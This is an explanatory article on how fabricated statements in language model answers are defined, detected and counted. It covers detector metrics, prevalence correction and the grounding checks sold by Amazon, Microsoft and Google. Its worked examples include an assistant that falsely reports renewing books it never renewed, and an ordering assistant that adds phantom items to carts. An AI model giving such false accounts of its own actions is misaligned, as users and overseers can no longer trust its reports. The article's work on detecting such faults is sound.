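# How fabricated statements in language model answers are detected, blocked and counted

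## What counts as fabricated, and what a count measures

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Prediction alone doesn't check the text against a document or the world, so a model can produce a wrong date, a court case that never took place or a report of work it never did, in the same fluent prose as its correct statements. Many companies that run these models add a detector, a second program that examines each answer and flags statements that look unsupported. The company may then log the flag, warn the reader, rewrite the answer or withhold it. Companies and researchers also count these flags and publish the result as a "hallucination rate".

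Studies define "hallucination" differently, so the word is a poor guide to what they counted. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term widened from text with no basis in the model's input, such as a detail in a summary that isn't in the article, to untrue output in general. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), applies it to incorrect, contradictory and fabricated content. The benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) defines a hallucination more narrowly, as an unsupported claim about the real world, and calls any other wrong output an error. However, its labelling instructions also class a misread question as a hallucination.

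### Five answers to one notice

Suppose a library puts an assistant on its website. The assistant can renew loans through a software tool, and it answers questions from a short notice. The notice is its grounding source, the text against which a detector checks an answer:

> Eastgate Library opens at 9 a.m. on weekdays. Members may borrow ten books at a time.

Over a morning the assistant gives five members these answers:

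1. "The library opens at 9 a.m. on weekdays." The notice supports this.
2. "You can borrow twelve books at a time." The notice contradicts this.
3. "The library is opposite the railway station." This is true, but the station does not appear in the notice.
4. "The Mill Road branch opens on Sundays." There is no Mill Road branch.
5. "I have renewed your books until 14 May." The assistant never called the renewal tool.

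Answers 2 to 5 are all ungrounded, meaning that the supplied source does not support them. Of these, 2, 4 and 5 are false, but only 4 and 5 are invented. The branch and the renewal do not exist, whereas answer 2 gives the wrong number for a real borrowing limit. (An answer can contradict the source and still be true. Answer 2 would be right if the library had raised its limit to twelve last month and nobody had updated the notice.) A fabricated statement is one presented as fact that no source, tool record or real-world referent supports, and answers 4 and 5 are the clear cases.

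*HAD* (2025), a taxonomy built for training detectors, has a similar split between "fact contradiction", which established knowledge refutes, and "fact fabrication", which includes people, concepts and objects with no basis in reality. Counts can depend on this distinction. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a blind expert review found five errors among 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Two of the errors gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. All five would count as false claims, but none as fabrications, since the reviewers identified no fabricated clinical content.

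Checkers differ in which of the five answers they can catch. An entailment model classifies one text as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards another. An operator can set it to flag either everything the source doesn't support or only what the source contradicts. A fact-checker, which can be a person or a language model with a search engine, looks for outside evidence. A record check compares the answer with the log of what the software did.

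| Answer | Source check, flags anything unsupported | Source check, flags contradictions only | Fact check with outside evidence | Check against the tool record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supported | Passes | Passes | Passes | No verdict |
| 2. Contradicted | Caught | Caught | Caught | No verdict |
| 3. Unsupported but true | False alarm | Passes | Passes | No verdict |
| 4. Unsupported and false | Caught | Missed | Caught, if evidence can settle it | No verdict |
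| 5. Action not done | Flagged, but so is a real renewal | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The third row causes most of the difficulty. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the two competing rules formally. Let R be the reference text and c a claim, meaning one checkable assertion taken from an answer. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any c that R does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is a hallucination only if it contains some c that R contradicts, or some specific c (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue. The rules agree on a correct answer with no additions and on a plainly wrong answer, but they disagree on a correct answer that adds something true but missing from R, as answer 3 does.

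In one test, people labeled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness and judged 499 correct. A strict entailment model, given the benchmark's short reference answers as its source, flagged 468 of those 499 as unsupported. Entailment depends only on the text the model receives, so the model can't distinguish a true addition to that text from a false one. The very short references make this close to a worst case for the model, since a full document would leave out fewer of the true additions.

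Model graders, which are language models used to judge another model's output, follow whichever rule the prompt contains. When only the instruction changed, from a faithfulness-style prompt to a factual-correctness one, GPT-5.4's false alarms on the same answers fell from 381 to 76, and the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms fell much less, from 84 to 54, so one wording can amount to different rules in different graders.

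Checking claims against a longer source still flags many true ones. *AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026) checked the claims of financial research agents against the full trace of each agent's work, including tool outputs and retrieved text, and then against outside evidence. Between 43% and 91% of the claims that the trace did not support turned out to be true, so calling every such claim a hallucination would have been wrong that often. The paper reserves "hallucinated" for claims that the trace does not support and outside evidence refutes. It labels a claim "unverified" if nobody can confirm or refute it, and some pure inventions probably get that label, since people seldom publish evidence that a report or a library branch does not exist. The rule also counts some errors as "grounded", such as a wrong figure that an agent repeats from a tool, because the trace includes the tool's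 output.

Checking Answer 5 requires the record. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed assistant that takes food and drink orders. The assistant's recurring faults included "phantom" additions to the customer's cart. Finding such a fault requires comparing the conversation with the cart, because no menu or web page could reveal it. The system's built-in grader scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, but it had no category for that comparison, and its recall for this class of fault was low.

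Another kind of checker uses no source. It asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning sign. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for language model applications, points out that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time produces no disagreement. If the assistant mentions Mill Road in all ten samples, answer 4 passes.

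### The unit of counting

After deciding what counts as fabricated, people must choose a unit to count. The common units, from smallest to largest, are the token span (a marked stretch of text), the claim, the sentence, the response and the whole conversation. Some systems treat each sentence as one claim, although a sentence such as "The Mill Road branch, opposite the station, opens on Sundays" contains three.

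*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) marks every error in 4,000 Arabic model responses. At least one error appears in 1,789 of the responses (44.7%), but there are 2,419 erroneous spans, because about a fifth of the faulty responses have more than one. Of those spans, 197 are a single word long, and an error rate per word would be far lower than the rate per response.

The gap between claims and responses has a simple cause. If each claim in an answer has probability c of being fabricated, independently of the others, then an answer with m claims contains at least one fabrication with probability

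1 − (1 − c)^m

At c = 1.5% and m = 18, the formula gives about 24%. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured nearly this case in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They tested retrieval-augmented systems, in which a language model answers from documents fetched for it, on questions about the European Union's data protection regulation. For GPT-5 with BM25 keyword search, 1.5% of claims were hallucinated by their definition, which includes merely unsupported claims, and 20.1% of answers contained at least one. The answers averaged about 18 claims. The observed 20.1% is a little below the formula's 24%, as expected when bad claims cluster in the same answers. Half of the 30 faulty answers had two or more.

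Counting hallucinations by answer instead of by claim can also reverse a ranking. On the same questions, GPT-4 with BM25 hallucinated in 2.9% of its claims, and the open model Mixtral-8x7B, using a different search method, did so in 4.7%. But GPT-4 wrote more than twice as many claims per answer, and 30.9% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 21.5% of Mixtral's. A lawyer who reads every answer in full may care about the rate per answer, while someone comparing the reliability of individual sentences will want the rate per claim.

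Refusals can lower a model's fabrication rate, depending on what the rate is divided by. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies invented software packages, names that a model tells a programmer to install although no such package exists. It reports one rate per package mentioned and another per output. A refusal mentions no packages, so it lowers only the second rate. Refusals ranged from 1.27% of outputs for one model to 31.51% for another. A model that refuses nearly a third of its tasks therefore looks safer per output without being any more accurate when it answers.

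A conversation with more turns is more likely to contain a fabrication. If a tenth of turns contain one, and turns are independent, 41% of five-turn conversations contain at least one. Real turns are not independent. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the rate per turn rises in later turns for research questions and medical guidelines and falls for coding. A single detector can provide data for several of these rates. Early documentation for the groundedness detector on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, lists a yes-or-no verdict on the whole text, the proportion of the text that is ungrounded and the position of each ungrounded passage.

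### From flags to a rate

Every detector flags some sound items and misses some fabricated ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fabricated. Recall is the share of fabricated items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Prevalence is the share of all items that are fabricated, flagged or not. To measure the first three, people have to label a sample by hand, as they did for RAGTruth, the benchmark behind many published error rates.

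Most detectors output a score, and the operator sets a threshold that determines which answers are flagged. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a source supports three of an answer's four claims, so the answer scores 0.75. The threshold is 0.85, so the system flags the answer and sends it to a person for review. With a threshold of 0.70, the answer would have passed. Raising this threshold catches more fabrications but also causes more false alarms. The right setting depends on which mistake does more harm in that deployment, so some vendors, including Amazon, let the customer choose it.

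The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) rates a detector across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't determine precision, which depends on the threshold in use and on how common fabrication is.

If a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate checks 1,000 answers, 50 of which (5%) are fabricated, it will flag 40 of the fabricated answers and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 flags are then correct, a precision of about 30%. An operator who published the flag rate as the fabrication rate would report 13.5%, nearly three times the true 5%. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the detector is right about 895 answers, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 950.

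The same detector's precision and flag rate depend on how many answers are fabricated. If 1% are fabricated, it flags 10.7% of all answers, and about one flag in thirteen is correct. If 40% are fabricated, precision rises to 84% and the flag rate, at 38%, is slightly too low. False flags and missed fabrications cancel out when a third of answers are fabricated, and above that the flag rate understates the problem. When fabrication is rare, many of even an excellent detector's flags are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which concerns content moderation, gives an example with a prevalence of 0.1%, where a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of the flags false.

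Epidemiologists met this problem decades ago with screening tests, and Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), supplied the adjustment. Flags come from two places, fabricated items that the detector catches and sound items that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives

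prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 0.05, which is the true rate of 5%. The formula requires a detector that does better than chance, meaning that its recall is higher than its false-positive rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition explicitly. When recall and the false-positive rate are close, the denominator is near zero, and small errors in the inputs produce very large errors in the result.

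Those inputs are also estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in the hand-labelled sample as well as in the flags. For the worked example, with recall measured on 100 fabricated answers and the false-positive rate on 100 sound ones, their variance formula gives a 95% interval from zero to nearly 14%. Almost all of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate. With 2,000 labelled sound answers, the interval narrows to roughly 1.4% to 8.6%. When fabrication is rare, an operator should therefore spend most of the labelling budget on sound answers.

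A larger sample does not help if it came from different traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when prevalence changes, but only if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose prevalence is still 5%, but the false-positive rate was 10% on the test set and is 13% on live answers, perhaps because they are longer. The detector now flags 16.35% of answers, and the formula, still using 10%, estimates prevalence at 9.1%. If the live false-positive rate is 5% instead, the formula returns a negative number. Shifts of this size do occur. In the labels that Valjakka and colleagues collected, GPT-5-mini with the factual-correctness prompt wrongly flagged about 6% of the sound answers from one small model and 22% of those from another.

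Grader errors distort comparisons between models most. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for several models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the gap between one grader's recall and false-positive rate was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. (The grader in his study marked answers as correct rather than fabricated, but the algebra is the same.) The reused correction reversed the order of the two models in that subject, and the confidence interval gave no sign of the error.

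The correction formula can't account for missed defects when a detector flags nothing, because with a flag rate of zero it can only return zero or less. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering assistant whose automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The correction is also unreliable when recall and the flag rate are measured in different units. In the same study, recall was measured in an earlier batch as 2 of 9 recurring fault patterns, while a flag rate is a share of conversations. Zhang and colleagues treat any result from combining the two as an order of magnitude.

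### What a flag sets off

An operator can respond to a flag in five ways: log it, warn the reader, rewrite the answer, block the answer, or send it to a person. The consequences of a mistake depend on which response the operator chooses, as the 1,000 answers above illustrate.

Logging is the least disruptive option. The 95 false alarms don't affect readers, though they inflate any figure the operator later draws from the log, and the 40 fabrications that the detector caught still reach readers. A log can also lead to no action. The ordering assistant's grader noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the company had connected its gate only to crashes and a few hard-coded tests, and the gate failed none of the 220.

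If flagged answers carry a warning, readers see 135 warnings, 95 of them wrong, and many will presumably stop looking at them after a while. The 10 fabricated answers without a warning may seem more credible because they lack one.

To rewrite an answer, a language model usually makes a second pass and removes or replaces the flagged statement. If the statement was flagged by mistake, the reader loses true information. For example, the library's answer loses its sentence about the railway station, and the member who needed directions doesn't know it was there. The second pass can also introduce a new fabrication, so a careful operator checks the rewritten text too.

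When a system blocks flagged answers, each of the 95 false alarms leaves a person without an answer. If a software agent is working through a task in many steps, a block can stop it from finishing its turn, and a false alarm then uses time and computing power while the agent redoes work that was already right. But blocking is the only automatic response that reliably keeps a detected fabrication from the reader. It can therefore make sense for answers about drug doses and be absurd for answers about library opening hours.

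Having a person review flags takes labour and adds delay, here 135 reviews to find 40 fabrications. Reviewers find more errors in the same time if something better than a single score picks the cases. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, experts found errors in 27.3% of the accepted claims that a second model grader had disputed, against 2.2% of accepted claims drawn at random. None of the five responses deals with the answers that the detector passed. Someone has to sample those separately, as the cardiology reviewers did. From the 100 claims they reviewed, the study estimates that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, with an interval from 95 to 963.

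## Grounding checks sold by Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell source checks through their cloud platforms, so a company that puts an assistant on its website doesn't have to build its own. The company's software sends an answer along with the text that should support it, and gets back a score or a verdict. All three services compare the answer only with that text. They would mark the library's true sentence about the railway station as unsupported, but would pass a wrong borrowing limit if it came from an out-of-date notice.

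Amazon scores the whole answer and also checks whether it addresses the user's question. Microsoft marks unsupported passages and can rewrite them, while Google checks each sentence separately. Because the services judge different units of text, their counts aren't interchangeable.

### Amazon's two scores

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, offers language models through its Bedrock service. Bedrock's Guardrails feature filters the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. In July 2024 AWS added the contextual grounding check, which filters unsupported answers. AWS's main guide to the check, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, describes three inputs: the grounding source, the query (the user's question) and the model's answer. The customer's software labels the source and the query so the guardrail can distinguish them.

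If the customer labels several passages as sources, the guardrail combines them and checks the answer against all of them. In principle, the library could include the renewal tool's log among the sources, so the assistant's false report of a renewal would contradict one of them.

The check gives each answer two scores between 0 and 1. The grounding score measures how well the source supports the answer, and any information that the source doesn't contain counts as ungrounded. The relevance score measures how well the answer responds to the question. In one AWS example, the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is correct and supported by the source, but it gets a low relevance score because the question was about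 Japan. "It is raining outside" gets low scores for both grounding and relevance.

The customer sets a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score. AWS doesn't allow a threshold of 1 because it would block everything. An answer that scores below either threshold triggers a detection. If the customer has chosen the action BLOCK, the guardrail then replaces the answer with a message the customer has written. With NONE, the answer goes through and the customer's software receives the details of the detection. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* dates the new options for handling detected content to April 2025.

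The NONE setting is more useful for measuring how well the check works. A customer can use it for a few weeks, have people label some of the flagged and unflagged answers, and choose a threshold before the check blocks any answers.

AWS limits the source to 100,000 characters, the query to 1,000 and the answer to 5,000. The answer limit is roughly 800 English words, which is more than enough for a customer service reply but too short for a long research summary.

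### The 23.99% charge

AWS illustrates the two scores with a bank's assistant. The source lists five facts: opening a checking account is free, keeping one costs $10 a month, international transfers carry a 1% transaction charge, domestic transfers are free, and the charge for paying a credit card bill late is 23.99%. The guide then gives four exchanges, shortened here:

| Question | Answer | Grounded? | Relevant? |
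|---|---|---|---|
| What fees does a checking account have? | $10 a month, free to open, free domestic transfers, 1% on international transfers | Yes | Yes |
| What is the transaction charge on a credit card? | 23.99% | No | Yes |
| What are the charges for using a checking account? | The late payment fee for a credit card is 23.99% | Yes | No |
| What are the charges for using a checking account? | A brokerage account costs $0.50 per trade | No | No |

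The second and third answers contain the same number. In the second, the model presents the late-payment charge as a transaction charge, which the source never mentions for credit cards. This error is harder to detect than it looks because the source doesn't deny that the card has a transaction charge. An entailment model could reasonably label the claim neutral, and a check that flags only contradictions would then miss it. Amazon's check catches the error because it flags any claim the source doesn't support.

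AWS announced the feature in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024), a post that runs nearly the same question with a grounding threshold of 0.85. The guardrail blocks the answer, which the post calls factually incorrect. The source shows only that the answer is unsupported, though it is probably also false, since a bank is unlikely to take 23.99% of every card purchase.

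The third answer is true and the source supports it, but the guardrail blocks it if its relevance score is below the threshold. In a similar example from the announcement, a user asks about transaction charges on a checking account, and the model replies with the monthly fee. The reply's relevance score is below the threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail blocks it. The model hadn't made anything up, but blocking the reply may well have been right, since the source contained a proper answer (1% on international transfers, nothing on domestic ones) that the model didn't give.

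AWS nevertheless calls both kinds of failure hallucinations. According to its guide, when both thresholds are set to 0.7, answers that score lower on either measure "will be detected as hallucinations and blocked". A customer who follows that wording and reports blocked answers as hallucinations is combining two different faults.

Suppose a bank's assistant gives 1,000 answers in a week and the guardrail makes no mistakes. Twenty answers are ungrounded and 50 are irrelevant, with 5 answers in both groups. The guardrail blocks 20 + 50 − 5 = 65 answers, or 6.5%, although only 2% are ungrounded. The next week, a television advert brings in people with vaguer questions, and irrelevant answers rise to 110. The guardrail now blocks 125 answers. The apparent hallucination rate has almost doubled, although there are still only 20 ungrounded answers, some of which may not be fabrications.

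The customer can avoid confusing grounding with relevance, since each score has its own threshold and action. A bank, for example, could block answers with low grounding and only log those with low relevance.

The relevance check has another problem when the assistant streams its answer, showing the text as the model writes it. The guardrail processes the answer in chunks, and one relevant chunk makes the whole answer relevant, so it can't mark an answer irrelevant until the last chunk arrives. AWS warns that a user can receive an irrelevant answer that the guardrail marks only after streaming ends. A log of detections can therefore include answers that users saw.

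The same rule makes the relevance check lenient with long answers, because an answer can pass if one chunk responds to the question, even when several others are off topic.

### Classic and Standard

AWS sells some of its filters in two tiers, Classic and Standard. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) announced the Standard tier for two other kinds of filter, and AWS later extended the choice of tiers to grounding checks.

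For grounding, the Classic and Standard tiers apply different rules about what an answer may add to its source. Suppose a member asks the library's assistant when the library opens on Tuesday, and the assistant replies, "Good question! Tuesday is a weekday, so we open at 9 a.m." The notice gives the opening time for weekdays but doesn't mention Tuesday. On Classic, both the inference about Tuesday and the phrase "Good question!" lower the grounding score, because AWS counts reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing as information that the source doesn't state. Standard supports answers that reason about the source or discuss it conversationally, and it gives more consistent scores to answers that say the same thing in different words.

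If the reply scored 0.6 on Classic and 0.9 on Standard, a threshold of 0.7 would block it on Classic and pass it on Standard. These scores are made up, because AWS publishes no such pair. AWS therefore advises customers who change tier to retest their thresholds on their own data. For conversational and reasoning uses on Standard, it suggests 0.7 for both scores as a starting point.

AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends Standard to customers for whom strict grounding "blocks too many valid responses". AWS is acknowledging that Classic raises false alarms, but it doesn't say how many. Standard's looser rule could let some fabrications through, because a check that accepts reasonable inferences has to judge which ones are reasonable, and some fabrications look like inferences. For example, "The library opens on weekdays, so the Mill Road branch does too" looks like a deduction,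 but there is no Mill Road branch. AWS describes Standard as "more robust" than Classic but doesn't publish how many fabrications either tier misses.

Some customers can't easily switch from Classic to Standard. Standard requires cross-Region inference, which lets AWS send the text to data centres in other regions, and AWS offers it for grounding checks in only 11 regions. Standard covers many more languages than Classic, which handles English, French and Spanish.

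Classic is also the default, and a customer can return to it by accident. When software updates a guardrail, the new settings replace the whole configuration, so if the update leaves out the tier, AWS resets the grounding check to Classic. An engineer who meant to change only the text of the blocking message could bring back the strict rule and increase the number of blocked answers, even if the model's answers hadn't changed. Anyone who plots block counts over time needs to show the tier and the thresholds on the same chart.

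### Microsoft's detection and rewriting

Microsoft sells its check, groundedness detection, as part of Azure AI Content Safety. Some developers had previously sent each answer to a general-purpose language model and asked whether the source supported it. Microsoft argued that this method missed too many ungrounded claims, and trained its own entailment model instead.

The customer sends the answer and one or more grounding sources, and can add the user's question. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the customer also picks a domain (medical or generic) and a task (summarization or question answering). Both choices change the detector's sensitivity, so the same answer and source could get a different verdict under "medical" than under "generic". The customer can choose a fast mode, which returns only a yes-or-no verdict, or a slower reasoning mode, which explains why each passage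 is ungrounded. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live applications and the reasoning mode for debugging.

Besides its verdict and a list of ungrounded passages, the detector returns the ungrounded proportion of the text, which Microsoft's *Quickstart* defines as a number from 0 to 1. In Microsoft's sample output, the listed passage is "12/hour." and the proportion is 1, so the detector classified the entire text as ungrounded. The proportion measures how much of the text is ungrounded rather than how many claims are, and a fabricated drug dose might take up only 1% of the words in a long medical summary.

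Microsoft also offers a correction feature, still in preview, that rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, a model summarizing internal documents writes, "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.1," but the source gives the version as v2.2. The detector marks "SuperWidget v2.1" as ungrounded, and the service returns a corrected sentence with "v2.2" instead. In the other examples, the service changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane and the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066.

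These cases are easy for a rewriter because the source contains the correct value, which the service can swap in. The source has no correct value for an invented statement, such as the library's Sunday opening at Mill Road, so the rewriter would have to delete the sentence. Microsoft's *Enforce Runtime Groundedness Detection*, a guide for companies that deploy software agents, confirms that correction can remove claims as well as rewrite them.

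In one of Microsoft's own examples, a correction introduces a new problem. A customer asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%, but the source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The number now matches the source, but the answer leaves out the date. A customer asking in 2026 would not see that the source supports this rate only as of July 2024 and that it might be out of date.

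An outdated source can do worse damage by causing the service to replace a correct answer with a false one. If the company had released v2.2 of its product that morning and the documents still listed v2.1, the service would "correct" an assistant that named v2.2. Microsoft advises customers to take version numbers directly from release notes and to keep financial sources current. The service can't detect errors in a source, and Microsoft acknowledges that the check doesn't stop attackers from planting misleading text in the documents.

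Microsoft lets the development team decide whether to apply corrections silently, send flagged answers to a person or block them. A team that corrects silently should at least store the original text, because without it nobody can tell whether the detector removed a fabrication or damaged a sound answer.

Microsoft still sold groundedness detection in 2026, when its *Azure AI Content Safety documentation* listed the feature without a preview label. The interface may still be in preview, since an undated edition of Microsoft's instructions gives a preview version from September 2024 as the current one. That edition allows 7,500 characters each for the question and the answer. An earlier edition caps the sources at 55,000 characters per request, about half of Amazon's limit. The detector officially supports only English. It accepts other languages, but Microsoft has optimized its accuracy for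 English, so the rate at which it flags answers from a French or Arabic assistant would be hard to interpret.

### Google's sentence-by-sentence check

Google's check grounding API (an interface through which one program calls another) receives an answer and a set of reference texts, which Google calls facts, but not the user's question. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the service splits the answer into sentences and treats each as one claim. It looks for facts that entail the whole sentence, attaches citations to them, and gives the answer an overall support score from 0 to 1. Without the question it can't judge relevance, so its scores don't combine irrelevance with lack of support the way Amazon's block counts do.

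A sentence that is only partly right counts as unsupported. In one of Google's examples, the answer reads, "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The first sentence gets a citation. The second gets none because Winslet's co-star was Leonardo DiCaprio, not Pitt. The answer's support score is 0.54.

Google describes the support score as loosely approximating the fraction of claims that the facts support, and a score of 0.54 for an answer with one supported sentence out of two fits that description. A ten-sentence answer with one fabricated sentence should therefore score around 0.9. A customer who accepts every answer above 0.7 would let it through, but would catch the same fabrication in a two-sentence answer. Filtering individual sentences avoids this problem. Google made that easier by adding a separate score for each claim, which became generally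 available in April 2025.

Google's service marks sentences like "Here is what I found." as requiring no check because they don't need support. An answer that opens with that sentence still scores 0.99 if its other sentences are supported. Amazon's Classic tier would lower the grounding score for that kind of phrase, which is another reason not to compare the two services' flag rates.

The customer can also set a citation threshold, which is 0.6 by default. At a higher threshold, the service requires stronger evidence before it cites a fact, so fewer sentences get citations. A customer who treats uncited sentences as unsupported will then count more unsupported sentences.

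Another of Google's *Titanic* examples suggests that citations also need checking, because a service can correctly judge a sentence to be supported and still cite the wrong fact for it. The answer includes the sentence "It was released in 1997." One of the two supplied facts gives the release date as 19 December 1997, but the example output cites the other, which describes the ship's sinking in 1912 and has no release date. The support score of 0.99 is fair, since the sentence is true and the supplied facts support it, but a reader who followed the citation wouldn't find the year. A customer who counted only the verdicts would miss the error. The wrong citation may be a slip in the documentation rather than real output.

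Google states that a check takes less than 500 milliseconds, fast enough for a chatbot to run one on every answer. An answer can have up to 4,096 tokens, which for this service means words and full stops. The customer can supply up to 200 facts of up to 10,000 characters each. Google recommends many short facts over one long one, and lets the customer label each with details such as its author. If a fact's author is labelled as Wikipedia, a sentence that attributes the fact to Wikipedia can count as grounded, while one that attributes it to the Government of Ontario scores lower.

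The check has been generally available since May 2024. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Search release notes*, Google renamed the surrounding product from Vertex AI Search to Agent Search in April 2026, and the entries up to August 2026 list no plan to retire the check. At launch, the check also had an experimental feature that showed which facts contradicted the answer and how strongly. The current guide doesn't list this feature among the outputs, so sentences that the facts contradict and sentences that they don't mention both end up without a citation.

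| Service | Uses the question? | Number it returns | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Yes | One score for grounding and one for relevance | 5,000 characters |
| Azure | Optional | Share of the text that is ungrounded | 7,500 characters |
| Google | No | Roughly the share of sentences that the facts support | 4,096 words and full stops |

All of these scores run from 0 to 1, but they aren't directly comparable. For the ten-sentence answer with one fabricated sentence, Google's score should be about 0.9 and Microsoft's about 0.1, if the detector marks only that sentence and the sentences are similar in length. Amazon's score can't be predicted, because AWS calls its scores confidence scores but doesn't publish how it calculates them.

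### What the companies publish about errors

Amazon has published one figure, in AWS's July 2024 announcement, which lists among the benefits of Guardrails that it "Filters over 75% hallucinated responses for RAG [retrieval-augmented generation] and summarization workloads". In the post, AWS doesn't say which answers it tested, who labelled them, which thresholds it used or what the false-positive rate was. A shorter AWS notice from the same day, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations & safeguard apps* (2024), describes the feature without the figure.

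BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* first repeats the claim almost word for word, as a claim about responses in two kinds of work. Further down, it gives a slightly broader version, in which Amazon claims to detect and filter more than 75% of "AI hallucinations" in various uses, with information extraction as an added example. This version counts hallucinations instead of responses.

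As AWS words it, the figure measures recall, the share of hallucinated responses that the guardrail blocks. High recall alone is easy to achieve, since a guardrail that blocked 80% of answers at random would block about 80% of hallucinated ones. Customers also need to know how many sound answers it blocks, which AWS's figure doesn't show. If 4% of answers are hallucinated and the guardrail catches 75% of them, about three quarters of its blocks are correct when it also blocks 1% of sound answers, but fewer than a quarter are correct when it blocks 10%.

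It is also unclear what AWS counted as "hallucinated" in the test. If it used the word as it does in its guide, the 75% covers irrelevant answers as well as ungrounded ones. For example, if a test set had 60 irrelevant and 40 ungrounded answers, a check that caught all the irrelevant ones but only 16 of the ungrounded ones would have a recall of 76% overall and 40% on ungrounded answers. The post gives no sign that this happened, but it doesn't rule it out.

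AWS also published the figure before it introduced tiers, so it can't describe the Standard version of the check. The 2024 notice recommends the check for conversational applications, but the current guide excludes conversational uses from Classic, presumably because the strict rule flagged too much ordinary conversation.

Microsoft and Google make softer claims. Microsoft's guide to its detector contains no error rates, and the company's descriptions vary in confidence. Its deployment guide calls the detector a safety net that "catches individual hallucinations on every response", which taken literally would mean a recall of 100%. When Microsoft launched the correction preview, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the more cautious and believable claim that the tool makes answers more consistent with their sources, without a guarantee of perfect accuracy.

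Google Cloud's guide gives a speed but no error rate. A related feature in Google's search product withholds poorly grounded answers. It has two levels of strictness, and Google Cloud warns that the stricter one comes "at the risk of losing some helpful answers" but doesn't estimate how many.

AWS and Google both acknowledge that strict settings reject some sound answers, but neither says how often. The rate depends on the customer's documents, questions and thresholds, but a false-positive rate on a named public test set would at least let buyers compare the three products before paying for one.

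### What the logs count

For day-to-day monitoring, AWS customers use CloudWatch, Amazon's service for tracking how software behaves. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists a count of requests to the guardrail and a count of those in which it intervened. Customers can break down the interventions by type of filter, which separates grounding checks from filters for personal data, for example. The breakdown combines interventions for low grounding and low relevance in one total.

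If a guardrail screens users' questions as well as the model's answers, dividing grounding interventions by all invocations gives a rate that is too low, because the grounding check applies only to answers. CloudWatch splits interventions by type of filter but doesn't split invocations that way. Customers can get a closer figure by counting only the invocations that CloudWatch labels as output. AWS's definition of an intervention also leaves unclear whether a detection with the action NONE counts as one, so a drop in interventions after a customer switches from BLOCK to NONE may not mean that the model has improved.

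In its troubleshooting advice, AWS suggests checking whether the metrics are increasing as one sign of how well a guardrail works. An increase can mean that the model has begun to fabricate more, but it can also mean that users are asking stranger questions, someone has raised a threshold or an update has reset the tier. The CloudWatch total doesn't show which of these caused the increase.

The record of each check is more informative. It contains the type of check (grounding or relevance), the score, the threshold that applied and the action the guardrail took, according to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*. A customer who stores these records can count low-grounding answers separately and work out how many answers a different threshold would have caught. Customers of Microsoft's service can build a similar count from the verdict and marked passages returned with each request.

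Google's output lets a customer count the sentences that needed support but got no citation. The customer should divide that count by the number of sentences that needed support, excluding those Google marks as requiring no check. Otherwise, an assistant would appear more accurate simply by writing more sentences such as "Here is what I found."

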